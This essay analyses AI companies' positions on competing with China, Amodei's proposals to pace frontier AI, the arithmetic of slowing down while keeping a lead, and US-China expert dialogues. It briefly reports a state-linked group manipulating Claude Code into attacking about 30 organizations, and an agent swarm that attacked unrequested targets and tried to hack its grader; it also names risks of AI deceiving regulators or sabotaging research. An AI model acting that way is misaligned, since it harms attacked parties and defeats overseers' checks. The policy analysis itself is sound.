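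Amodei was more explicit the next month, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He called export controls the most important American national security policy in any field, and expected whoever dominated AI to have "military and economic dominance everywhere". He also asked for government testing of AI models, help against Chinese industrial espionage, and about 50 gigawatts of additional power for the industry by 2027, roughly what the US grid added in 2024.

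Michael Froman, the council's president, asked Amodei about the Biden administration's dialogue with China on AI. As in his interview with Schneider the month before, he supported talks but was "not especially optimistic". He could imagine democracies passing laws to restrain their own companies, but found it hard to imagine two rivals slowing down significantly when AI had so much economic and military value. He was more hopeful about limited measures against AI that acts against human interests, which he compared to cooperation on nuclear safety.

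Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, took a harder line before a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies rather than coexistence, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Chhabra made four recommendations:

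- Keep Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, out of China, along with the somewhat older H200.
- Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including parts and servicing, and press allies to match them.
- Stop Chinese companies from renting restricted computing power abroad, and consider barring them from the most advanced American models.
- Agree on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI with allies.

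Chhabra's most striking evidence was a hacking campaign that Anthropic had detected in September. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into attacking about 30 organizations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The campaign shows that Chinese hackers will use powerful AI when they can get it. It is weaker evidence for chip controls, because the hackers used an American company's model and did not need to train their own.

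Chip controls cost Anthropic little directly, since it sells access to models and not chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra also expected the standards for trustworthy AI to make allied countries prefer American models.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has also given up revenue to restrict access to Claude. It already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region.

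Chhabra said Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get American AI while still subject to Chinese laws that can force them to share data with the army and intelligence services. Anthropic also did not want Claude to help Chinese products win customers worldwide. It knew of no other leading AI company with such a rule. Anthropic later said the rule meant giving up "significant short-term revenue", but gave no figure.

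Turning away paying customers is better evidence that a company believes in a danger than testimony alone. But Anthropic's ban also benefits it commercially, by making it harder for Chinese competitors to build products on Claude or copy it through distillation. If Congress applied the rule to every American company, as Chhabra suggested it consider, Anthropic's rivals could no longer sell to the customers it had turned away. A company can reasonably want its competitors to share the cost of a rule it thinks necessary.

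A company with 49% Chinese ownership could still buy access under the ban, and Anthropic's accusations of large-scale distillation suggest that some Chinese developers got around its restrictions.

### Microsoft and foreign markets

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at the same hearing as Altman. In *Winning the AI race*, he was most concerned about which country's technology the rest of the world would adopt. He cited telephone networks as a warning. American and European companies set the early standards, but Huawei invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidized its sales, and Huawei's equipment became the backbone of networks in many countries. Smith saw early signs that China would try the same with AI by offering developing countries subsidized chips and data centers.

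Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for faster permits, a better electrical grid, more research funding, access to government data, and help with training workers. Microsoft estimated that the United States would need half a million new electricians over ten years. Smith supported export rules that would keep chips from being diverted to China, but he opposed the diffusion rule's limits on how many chips countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India could receive, because customers there might turn to Chinese suppliers.

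Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure and building in more than 40 countries, so the limits would have restrained its own growth. Smith did not mention any talks or agreement with China.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia loses possible sales whenever export controls tighten, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Anthropic's starting goal when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, "America must win the global AI competition." He thought it would be best for the country if the world's AI infrastructure ran on American technology. He also wanted the United States to get the most advanced chips first and to have the most of them. He defended open models because they let researchers examine and improve AI.

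Huang's principles support selling more chips to China, though he did not ask outright to do so. If China belongs to the world that should build on American technology, Nvidia could sell it older chips, or fewer of them, while the United States kept its advantage. Chinese developers would keep depending on an American supplier, and Huawei would lose revenue it could spend on developing better chips. Even Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls might stimulate the Chinese chip industry.

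The US government has moved partway toward this position. The Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced chips in 2022. In December 2025, the month of Chhabra's testimony, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25% of the proceeds, which gives the government a financial interest in the sales. In January, the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

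Chhabra had already answered the argument about dependence, saying that Beijing wants to make its own chips whatever the United States does and would buy American ones only until it could replace them. In the meantime, those chips would give Chinese companies "breathing room" to improve their models and win foreign markets.

The disagreement depends largely on whether American chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. As long as a memory shortage limits Huawei's production, Huawei can probably sell nearly every chip it makes, so Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's total. This favors Anthropic's position for the next few years. Huang's argument would be stronger if Huawei could produce enough chips for the whole Chinese market, because a ban would then take sales from Nvidia without denying China much compute.

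The senators who questioned Huang were more concerned about illegal sales. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "losing this race is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security to increase profits. Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. But he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

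The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands. It also reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November on remote access to American chips, the loophole Chhabra had wanted closed. Smuggling is a reason to improve enforcement, but it does not show whether legal sales would help or harm the United States.

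### How the requests conflict

| Statement | Danger described | Main requests | Talks or agreements with China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's July 2024 article, in Axios | Authoritarian states lead in AI and use it for spying and cyberweapons | Security, data centers, power, export rules | Possible global body like the nuclear agency or ICANN | OpenAI needs data centers and power |
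| Anthropic, February 2025 | Authoritarian military dominance; misuse; AI acting on its own | Control of the chip supply chain; enforced transparency | International discussions, without naming China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | China overtakes the United States by 2030 | Relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works, chip controls, energy | None | Lower legal and data costs; public support for data centers |
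| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | Chinese parity or dominance; AI acting against human interests | Chip controls, model testing, security, energy | Supports dialogue; hopes for narrow safety measures | Weaker Chinese competitors; more power |
| Altman for OpenAI, May 2025 | Authoritarian AI prevails | Infrastructure | None | Investment in Stargate |
| Smith for Microsoft, May 2025 | China wins foreign markets | Permits, training, research, fewer limits on exports to allies | None | Data centers in more than 40 countries |
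| Chhabra for Anthropic, December 2025 | Chinese dominance; cyberattacks | Controls on chips, equipment and access to models | None | Weaker Chinese competitors; demand for American models |
| Huang for Nvidia, December 2026 | The United States loses the AI competition | American technology worldwide; support for open models | None | Chip sales |

The companies agree that the United States must stay ahead of China but disagree about how. OpenAI argued in 2025 that state AI laws would help China. Anthropic's statement later that year defended a California law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. In it, Amodei replied that the real risk to the American lead was selling chips to China. Amodei called himself a "big supporter" of the diffusion rule, while OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to remove its limits on chip exports to friendly countries.

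They disagree about open models too. Most organizations that commented on the AI Action Plan wanted targeted export controls, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. But the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the government not to restrict exports of open models, citing American competitiveness. Huang also thinks open models are good for the United States. Anthropic's proposal to keep Chinese companies away from the most advanced American models could not work for models that anyone can download.

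Smith and Chhabra drew different lessons from the same history. Smith concluded from Huawei's success that American companies should export faster. Chhabra compared AI to the contest over 5G phone networks and concluded that the United States should not fill gaps in China's supply. Both could be right, since Smith was thinking mainly of third countries and Chhabra of China.

Wanting to beat China therefore does not settle which policy to choose. Opponents of a law must still show that it slows American companies more than it protects the public, and opponents of a chip sale must show that it strengthens Chinese developers more than it weakens Huawei. Most of the requests would also make or save money for the company making them, which is a reason to examine the evidence for each policy separately. Requests that would burden the company making them deserve more trust, such as Amodei's support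 for the California law, which Anthropic has to obey.

### Which companies speak of agreements

In 2025, Amodei came closest to supporting an agreement with China, but only in answer to Froman's question. When Froman asked what Anthropic had proposed for the AI Action Plan, Amodei listed six elements, covering export controls, model testing, espionage, medicine, energy and the economy. Talks with China were not among them. Anthropic later supported discussions with Chinese experts "when possible" in its paper on 2028. OpenAI was more supportive of cooperation with Beijing in 2023 and again in September 2026, but it left the subject out of its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan and Altman's written testimony.

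The setting partly explains this omission. The White House wanted ideas for American dominance, and senators had called one hearing "Winning the AI Race", so a witness who left out diplomacy may still favor it. Smith and Huang also did not describe AI as a danger to humanity, so they had less reason to bring up an agreement to slow down.

Anthropic had more reason to do so, because it warns that people may lose control of AI. Chhabra complained that leading Chinese developers do not commonly publish tests for misalignment. The obvious remedy would be to ask them to test their models before release and publish the results. Chhabra proposed that standard, but only for the United States to develop and promote with its allies. Asking China to adopt it too would not have required the United States to give up any chips or any of its lead, though Anthropic could argue that allies would agree sooner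 and that China might ignore the standard.

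## The 2026 calls to slow down without losing the American lead

In 2025, AI companies mostly asked Washington to help them move faster than China. In 2026, several also asked for help slowing down. Dario Amodei, who made the most detailed proposals, still wanted the United States to lead, so how much he would slow down depended on how far ahead the country was.

### The June paper and the July letter

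On June 4, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI Builds Itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement. The institute wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but concluded that "a meaningful slowdown or pause" would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted that passage, called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race cannot slow down.

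The Council also predicted that self-improving AI would shorten the time between innovations from months to "literally seconds". If that happened, even a tiny lead could be decisive, but it would be too short to leave time for safety work. But training a large model still takes weeks, and the later proposals for slowing down are all based on the assumption that innovations will still come months apart.

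The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They wanted the US government to support international work on the rules and technical methods that a deliberate slowdown would require.

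This was a request for the means to slow down, which is the kind of request the way-out rule calls for. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but it did not commit them to going slower.

### Amodei's three steps

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes this as the week AI safety "hit the big time". At the end of that week, on September 12, Amodei published his own call to slow down.

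In January, he had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed.

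The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because other companies, including Anthropic, had seen milder versions of it.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier proposals for a pause. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, the models were capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. On this view, a country should wait to use its lead to slow down until the extra time is useful.

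His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
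2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said pacing would give companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm that they had done so.

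The third step has a limit. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this "would pose grave danger". He expected Chinese developers to take risks with alignment that American companies were trying to avoid. He also feared that if the Chinese systems did stay under control, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

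Bessent had cited the same danger as a reason to reject any pause. Amodei concluded only that the slowdown must be limited, and he wanted to hold China back to allow a greater slowdown. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China.

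### Who backed the plan and who rejected it

Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the plan the same day, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also favored it, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had a commercial reason to disagree, had come out against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

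President Trump rejected the idea within days, calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Hsiao (2026) also reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Beijing treated the essay as evidence that the United States wanted to hold China down. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies considered the safety concerns overblown or self-serving and that Congress was divided. Garekar thought major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident.

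Other critics thought Amodei was the wrong person to lead a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' ranking would benefit Anthropic, and Amodei had promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

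This is a good reason to want governments to set the pace. It explains less well why the industry supported the plan, because Altman and Musk supported it too and their companies were trailing. The first step also exposes Anthropic to outsiders who could report embarrassing failures.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complained instead that Amodei was stirring up an AI cold war. Days after calling for global coordination, Amodei had told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

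### Amodei's second essay

On November 30, Amodei turned his plan into proposals for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those that companies use only internally.

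Under the speed limit, a company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei intends this to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Companies could still use AI for more ordinary research tasks.

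According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. OpenAI argued in 2025 that state laws would help China win. Amodei answers that kind of argument by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. To restrain China, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

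In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that a pause would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. He still supported coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

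A week later, Amodei sounded more open to a pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last. He preferred measures that would slow AI worldwide, such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

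The two statements conflict less than they seem to. China could not build AI first while obeying the same freeze, so Amodei's first objection would no longer apply. A temporary freeze would delay AI's benefits without forfeiting them. His doubt that a freeze is feasible would remain, and whether it is justified depends on what Beijing would accept and what inspectors could check.

### How much slowing a lead allows

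Amodei's limit can be written as simple arithmetic. Suppose American companies are on course to build a dangerous kind of AI, and Chinese companies would build it *L* months later. If the Americans delay and the Chinese do not, each month of delay takes a month off the lead. To stay at least *m* months ahead, the Americans can delay by no more than *L* − *m* months. If they need *N* extra months to make the system safe, they will be short by:

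*N* − (*L* − *m*)

If the result is zero or less, the lead is long enough.

Suppose the safety work needs 24 extra months and the United States wants to stay two months ahead. With a six-month lead, its companies could slow down by four months, which is 20 months less than the safety work needs. An 18-month lead would let them slow down by 16 months, leaving them eight months short. They would need a 26-month lead to finish the work.

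The table uses the same two-month margin. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Lead | Slowing it allows | Shortfall if safety needs 12 months | Shortfall if safety needs 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 11 months | 23 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| 18 months | 16 months | None | 8 months |
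| 24 months | 22 months | None | 2 months |

The last two columns use 12 and 24 months because Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead was then about six months, give or take three, so even the highest estimate was less than one extra year. Amodei therefore wanted more time than his own limit allowed, unless the lead grew or China slowed down too.

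The lead that Anthropic hoped for in its May paper, 12 to 24 months by 2028, would come much closer to being long enough. A 24-month lead would let the United States slow down by a year with months to spare, and would almost be long enough for a two-year slowdown. This is the best argument for combining pacing with export controls. But Amodei expected a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months of September 2026, so a lead that arrives in 2028 would be too late to help with that.

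The size of the safety margin also matters. Amodei told Schneider in 2025 that a country two years ahead might spend six months on safety, which would leave a margin of 18 months. He admitted even then that the approach "may be futile". If a government insisted on an 18-month margin, a six-month lead would allow no slowing. A two-month margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate of the lead, so a government using it could fall behind without knowing.

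### Which lead to measure

Bauschard objects that people who talk about leading in AI rarely say what kind of lead they mean. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, or better drones. He argues that a difference in capability matters only if it lets one side do something that the other cannot defend against.

The lead that matters for pacing therefore depends on the danger. If the worry is a swarm of hacking agents, the relevant measure is the gap in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months for the best open-weight model it tested. Factories and supply chains also matter if the worry is a Chinese army with better drones, and a few months' lead in models may then matter much less.

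The usual measurements also show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but a government planning a slowdown needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. If American companies have advanced quickly by using their own best models for research, Chinese companies with weaker models and fewer chips could need longer to make the same progress. American companies could then slow down more than the table suggests without losing their lead.

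A single company's lead likewise limits how much it can slow down, and its nearest competitor is usually American. In July, one point separated Anthropic's best model from OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index, so neither company could have slowed much without losing its place to the other. Amodei's second step addresses this problem by having all the American companies slow down together, so that the limit becomes their lead over China.

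### Whether slowing down would slow China too

The formula assumes that Chinese companies keep their pace when American companies slow down. They might not, because they partly depend on American work. In August, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal.

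To include this effect, suppose that each month of American delay also delays China by a fraction *s* of a month. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *s* months per month of delay, so the longest possible delay is (*L* − *m*) / (1 − *s*). With a six-month lead, a two-month margin and *s* equal to one-half, American companies could slow down by eight months instead of four. A two-year delay would require *s* to be five-sixths, which would mean that Chinese progress depended almost entirely on American progress. These values are also only illustrative.

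The real value is uncertain. Anthropic's accusations of large-scale distillation suggest it is well above zero, as do the November reports that Chinese models were falling behind partly because of a crackdown on distillation. But Chinese companies also do their own research, and they could keep learning from models that American companies had already released.

If the crackdown lets American companies stop Chinese developers from copying their models, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress will then depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China. A government that plans to slow down should therefore not count on the full benefit of both the larger lead and the slowdown in China.

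*America First*, a newsletter essay prompted by the employees' letter, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. If Chinese developers could not overtake the leader without copying it, no agreement would be needed to keep them behind. Moonshot's strong results in 2026 make that assumption hard to rely on.

Amodei has acknowledged the reverse effect within the industry. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic can better persuade other companies to adopt safe practices when it is in front, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If followers include Chinese companies, then some of the effort to stay ahead also speeds up the country that the United States is trying to outrun.

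### What a waiting period would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Amodei's waiting periods would add before two milestones (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The first is AI that can fully automate AI research at the level of the best human researchers, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
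|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians, and the range of outcomes is wide. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The shorter estimates assume that the wait would continue while AI improved rapidly. Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day wait.

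Repeating the wait for every model would not add up to much more than a few months, because research would continue during each wait with the previous model's help. The company would lose only the extra help that its newest model could have given. The project found that delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research went on would have an even smaller effect, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly low.

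The longer waiting period, 60 to 90 days, would delay the second milestone by roughly four months. With a six-month lead and a two-month margin, that is about as long as American companies can slow down. The delay would still be less than half of an extra year, the shorter of the periods Amodei wanted. Lifland supports the wait as a good first step but would make it longer.

### Stronger ways to slow American companies

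In August, the AI Futures Project had already suggested four ways for Washington to slow its own companies. Lifland and colleagues would generally start with the simplest and move toward those that are harder to administer:

- **A temporary pause.** The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training better models.
- **Rules on how companies use compute.** For example, at least 70% could go to outside customers and 25% to safety work. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they could not quietly use it to make models more powerful.
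- **A limit on the AI used for research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work. The government could, for example, forbid any company to create a risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe above 1% a month.

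The researchers would choose either the second or the third option. The nine-month limit is similar to Amodei's waiting period but at least three times as long. In the long run they prefer the last option, because it would let companies advance when they had good evidence of safety. It is also the easiest to abuse or get wrong, since nobody can measure such risks precisely, while an auditor can check a percentage of compute much more easily.

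They believe the government could begin pacing with "essentially no further preparation". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) are less confident in governments, which they count among the institutions that cannot keep up with AI. The US government has at least shown that it can stop a product, since Parekh reports that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. Controlling what a company does with a model inside its own data centers is harder, because officials need to know that the model exists and what the company is using it for.

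### Why a slowdown of years would need an agreement

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" companies can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination in his November essay. Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the research.

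A Chinese lag of months could never provide that much time. If safety needed five extra years, a six-month lead minus a two-month margin would leave the United States 56 months short. A two-year lead, the most that Anthropic hoped for by 2028, would still leave it 38 months short. Export controls can make a real difference if the missing time is a year or two, but only an agreement with China could provide many years.

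Nobody knows which estimate is right. The two sides also have different goals. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, while Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligent AI would be safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives some support to the longer estimate. In a post reproduced by Smith, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Without a plan, researchers cannot be confident of finishing in a year or two, though they may find one sooner than they expect.

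The AI Futures Project would put the possible measures in this order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The project has a detailed proposal called Plan A and also considers an alternative, Plan S, acceptable.
3. If the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. The project calls this Plan B.

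Plan B is close to what Amodei proposes to do now. He would slow development as far as the American lead allows, while holding back Chinese developers and pursuing coordination. The AI Futures Project recommends this approach after an attempt at an agreement has failed.

The weak point of the project's plan is the opening pause. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, a complete stop uses up a month of the American lead every month. With a six-month lead, and two months of it kept as a margin, American negotiators would have four months to get a deal. They would have eight if American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping. Beijing could wait, and the offer to resume in Plan B would be less frightening once most of the lead was gone.

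A pause could still help the talks if Chinese leaders doubt that Americans believe their own warnings. If the American government stopped its own companies, it would give up something valuable, which is more convincing than a speech. Smith argues that China must become "properly scared" of AI, and a visibly worried country may be better at spreading that fear. But the pause would be most convincing if Washington could show Beijing the evidence that had frightened it.

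### The objection that any slowdown helps China

Many critics reject even a slowdown short enough to preserve the American lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who treats AI as a contest that one country will win. On this view, each month that American companies give up brings Chinese companies a month closer, and Beijing gives nothing in return.

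There is a good case for this view. The lead could be smaller than estimates suggest, particularly if a Chinese company or the Chinese army has an unreleased model. A slowdown could also last longer than planned, because laws are hard to repeal and agencies tend to be cautious. If the United States found it had fallen behind, it might not be able to speed up fast enough to catch up. Even while it lasts, a smaller lead is worth less, because American companies would have less time to sell better products and American agencies would have less time to fix their defenses.

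These drawbacks are real, but they do not show that slowing down would be a mistake. A lead adds no safety if the leader can never use any of it to be careful. And as Max Tegmark argued against the entente strategy, a country gains nothing by being first if it loses control of what it builds. Slowing down by a month or two while watching Chinese progress closely would put the lead at little risk, but if the lead were only six months, a two-year slowdown would justify the critics' fears unless China slowed down too.

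Hal Brands takes a position between the critics and the AI Futures Project in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He thinks the United States can slow down AI and stay ahead of China, but that a country considering a slowdown must "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint".

The arithmetic supports him, because the lead never shrinks if China delays by a month for every month that the United States does. American companies could take the extra year or two, or longer if safety requires it, and stay ahead. Even if China slowed only half as much as the United States, the lead would last twice as long as if China did not slow at all. But Beijing would have less to gain from such a deal, since preserving the American lead would keep China in second place.

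## Talks between American and Chinese experts and officials

A slowdown of several years would need China's consent, and asking is the only way to find out whether China would agree. American and Chinese experts have discussed limits on AI in unofficial meetings since 2019, and the two governments held their first talks on the subject in 2024. By early December 2026, they had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and that each government should warn the other about serious AI accidents, but neither had promised to slow down AI development.

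### How unofficial talks work

People in Track II talks speak only for themselves. A retired diplomat can suggest that her country accept foreign inspectors, and her government can disown the idea, whereas an official who said the same thing might give away a bargaining position. Experts can also spend days on technical questions that ministers have no time for, such as whether an inspector could tell that a data center was training a new model.

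The talks usually start with the facts. If both sides agree that AI systems can already deceive their makers, they can discuss what neither country should allow an AI to do (the "red lines"), and then how each would know that the other was complying. The rules normally let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Afterward, the participants brief officials at home, who may adopt an idea, ignore it, or simply learn what worries the other side.

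Organizers like to invite former ministers and scientists who advise governments, because the results matter only if someone in power hears about them. But people with such access are less independent. Chinese experts rarely attend these meetings without official approval, so their views may be close to a government message. Their views are therefore a good indication of what Beijing would tolerate, but they offer little check on the government. American participants can speak more freely, but many of them already want an agreement, and their own government may ignore them.

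### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known example. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project, helped run the conferences for decades, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

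Their clearest influence was on nuclear testing. The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a test ban, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year.

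Kennedy's government had asked for eight to ten inspections and would not accept fewer than seven. In 1963 the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They kept testing underground for almost three decades. The scientists had taken an idea from a conference to a head of government in three months, but they could not persuade either government to accept the remaining risk.

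Their influence on missile defense took longer. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this in 1967. The two countries limited missile defenses in 1972, eight years after the conference, which is longer than most AI developers think they have. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives contacts among scientists much of the credit for the change in Soviet thinking, though missile defenses were also expensive and might not have worked.

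### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI's nearest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao of China, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

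The experts first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. The Ditchley statement called for governments to register and audit the most capable models, and to set red lines that would require a developer to shut a system down. It also called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

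In March 2024, a larger group met in Beijing and wrote the red lines. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed, as did two Chinese participants with official connections: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. They agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
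- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

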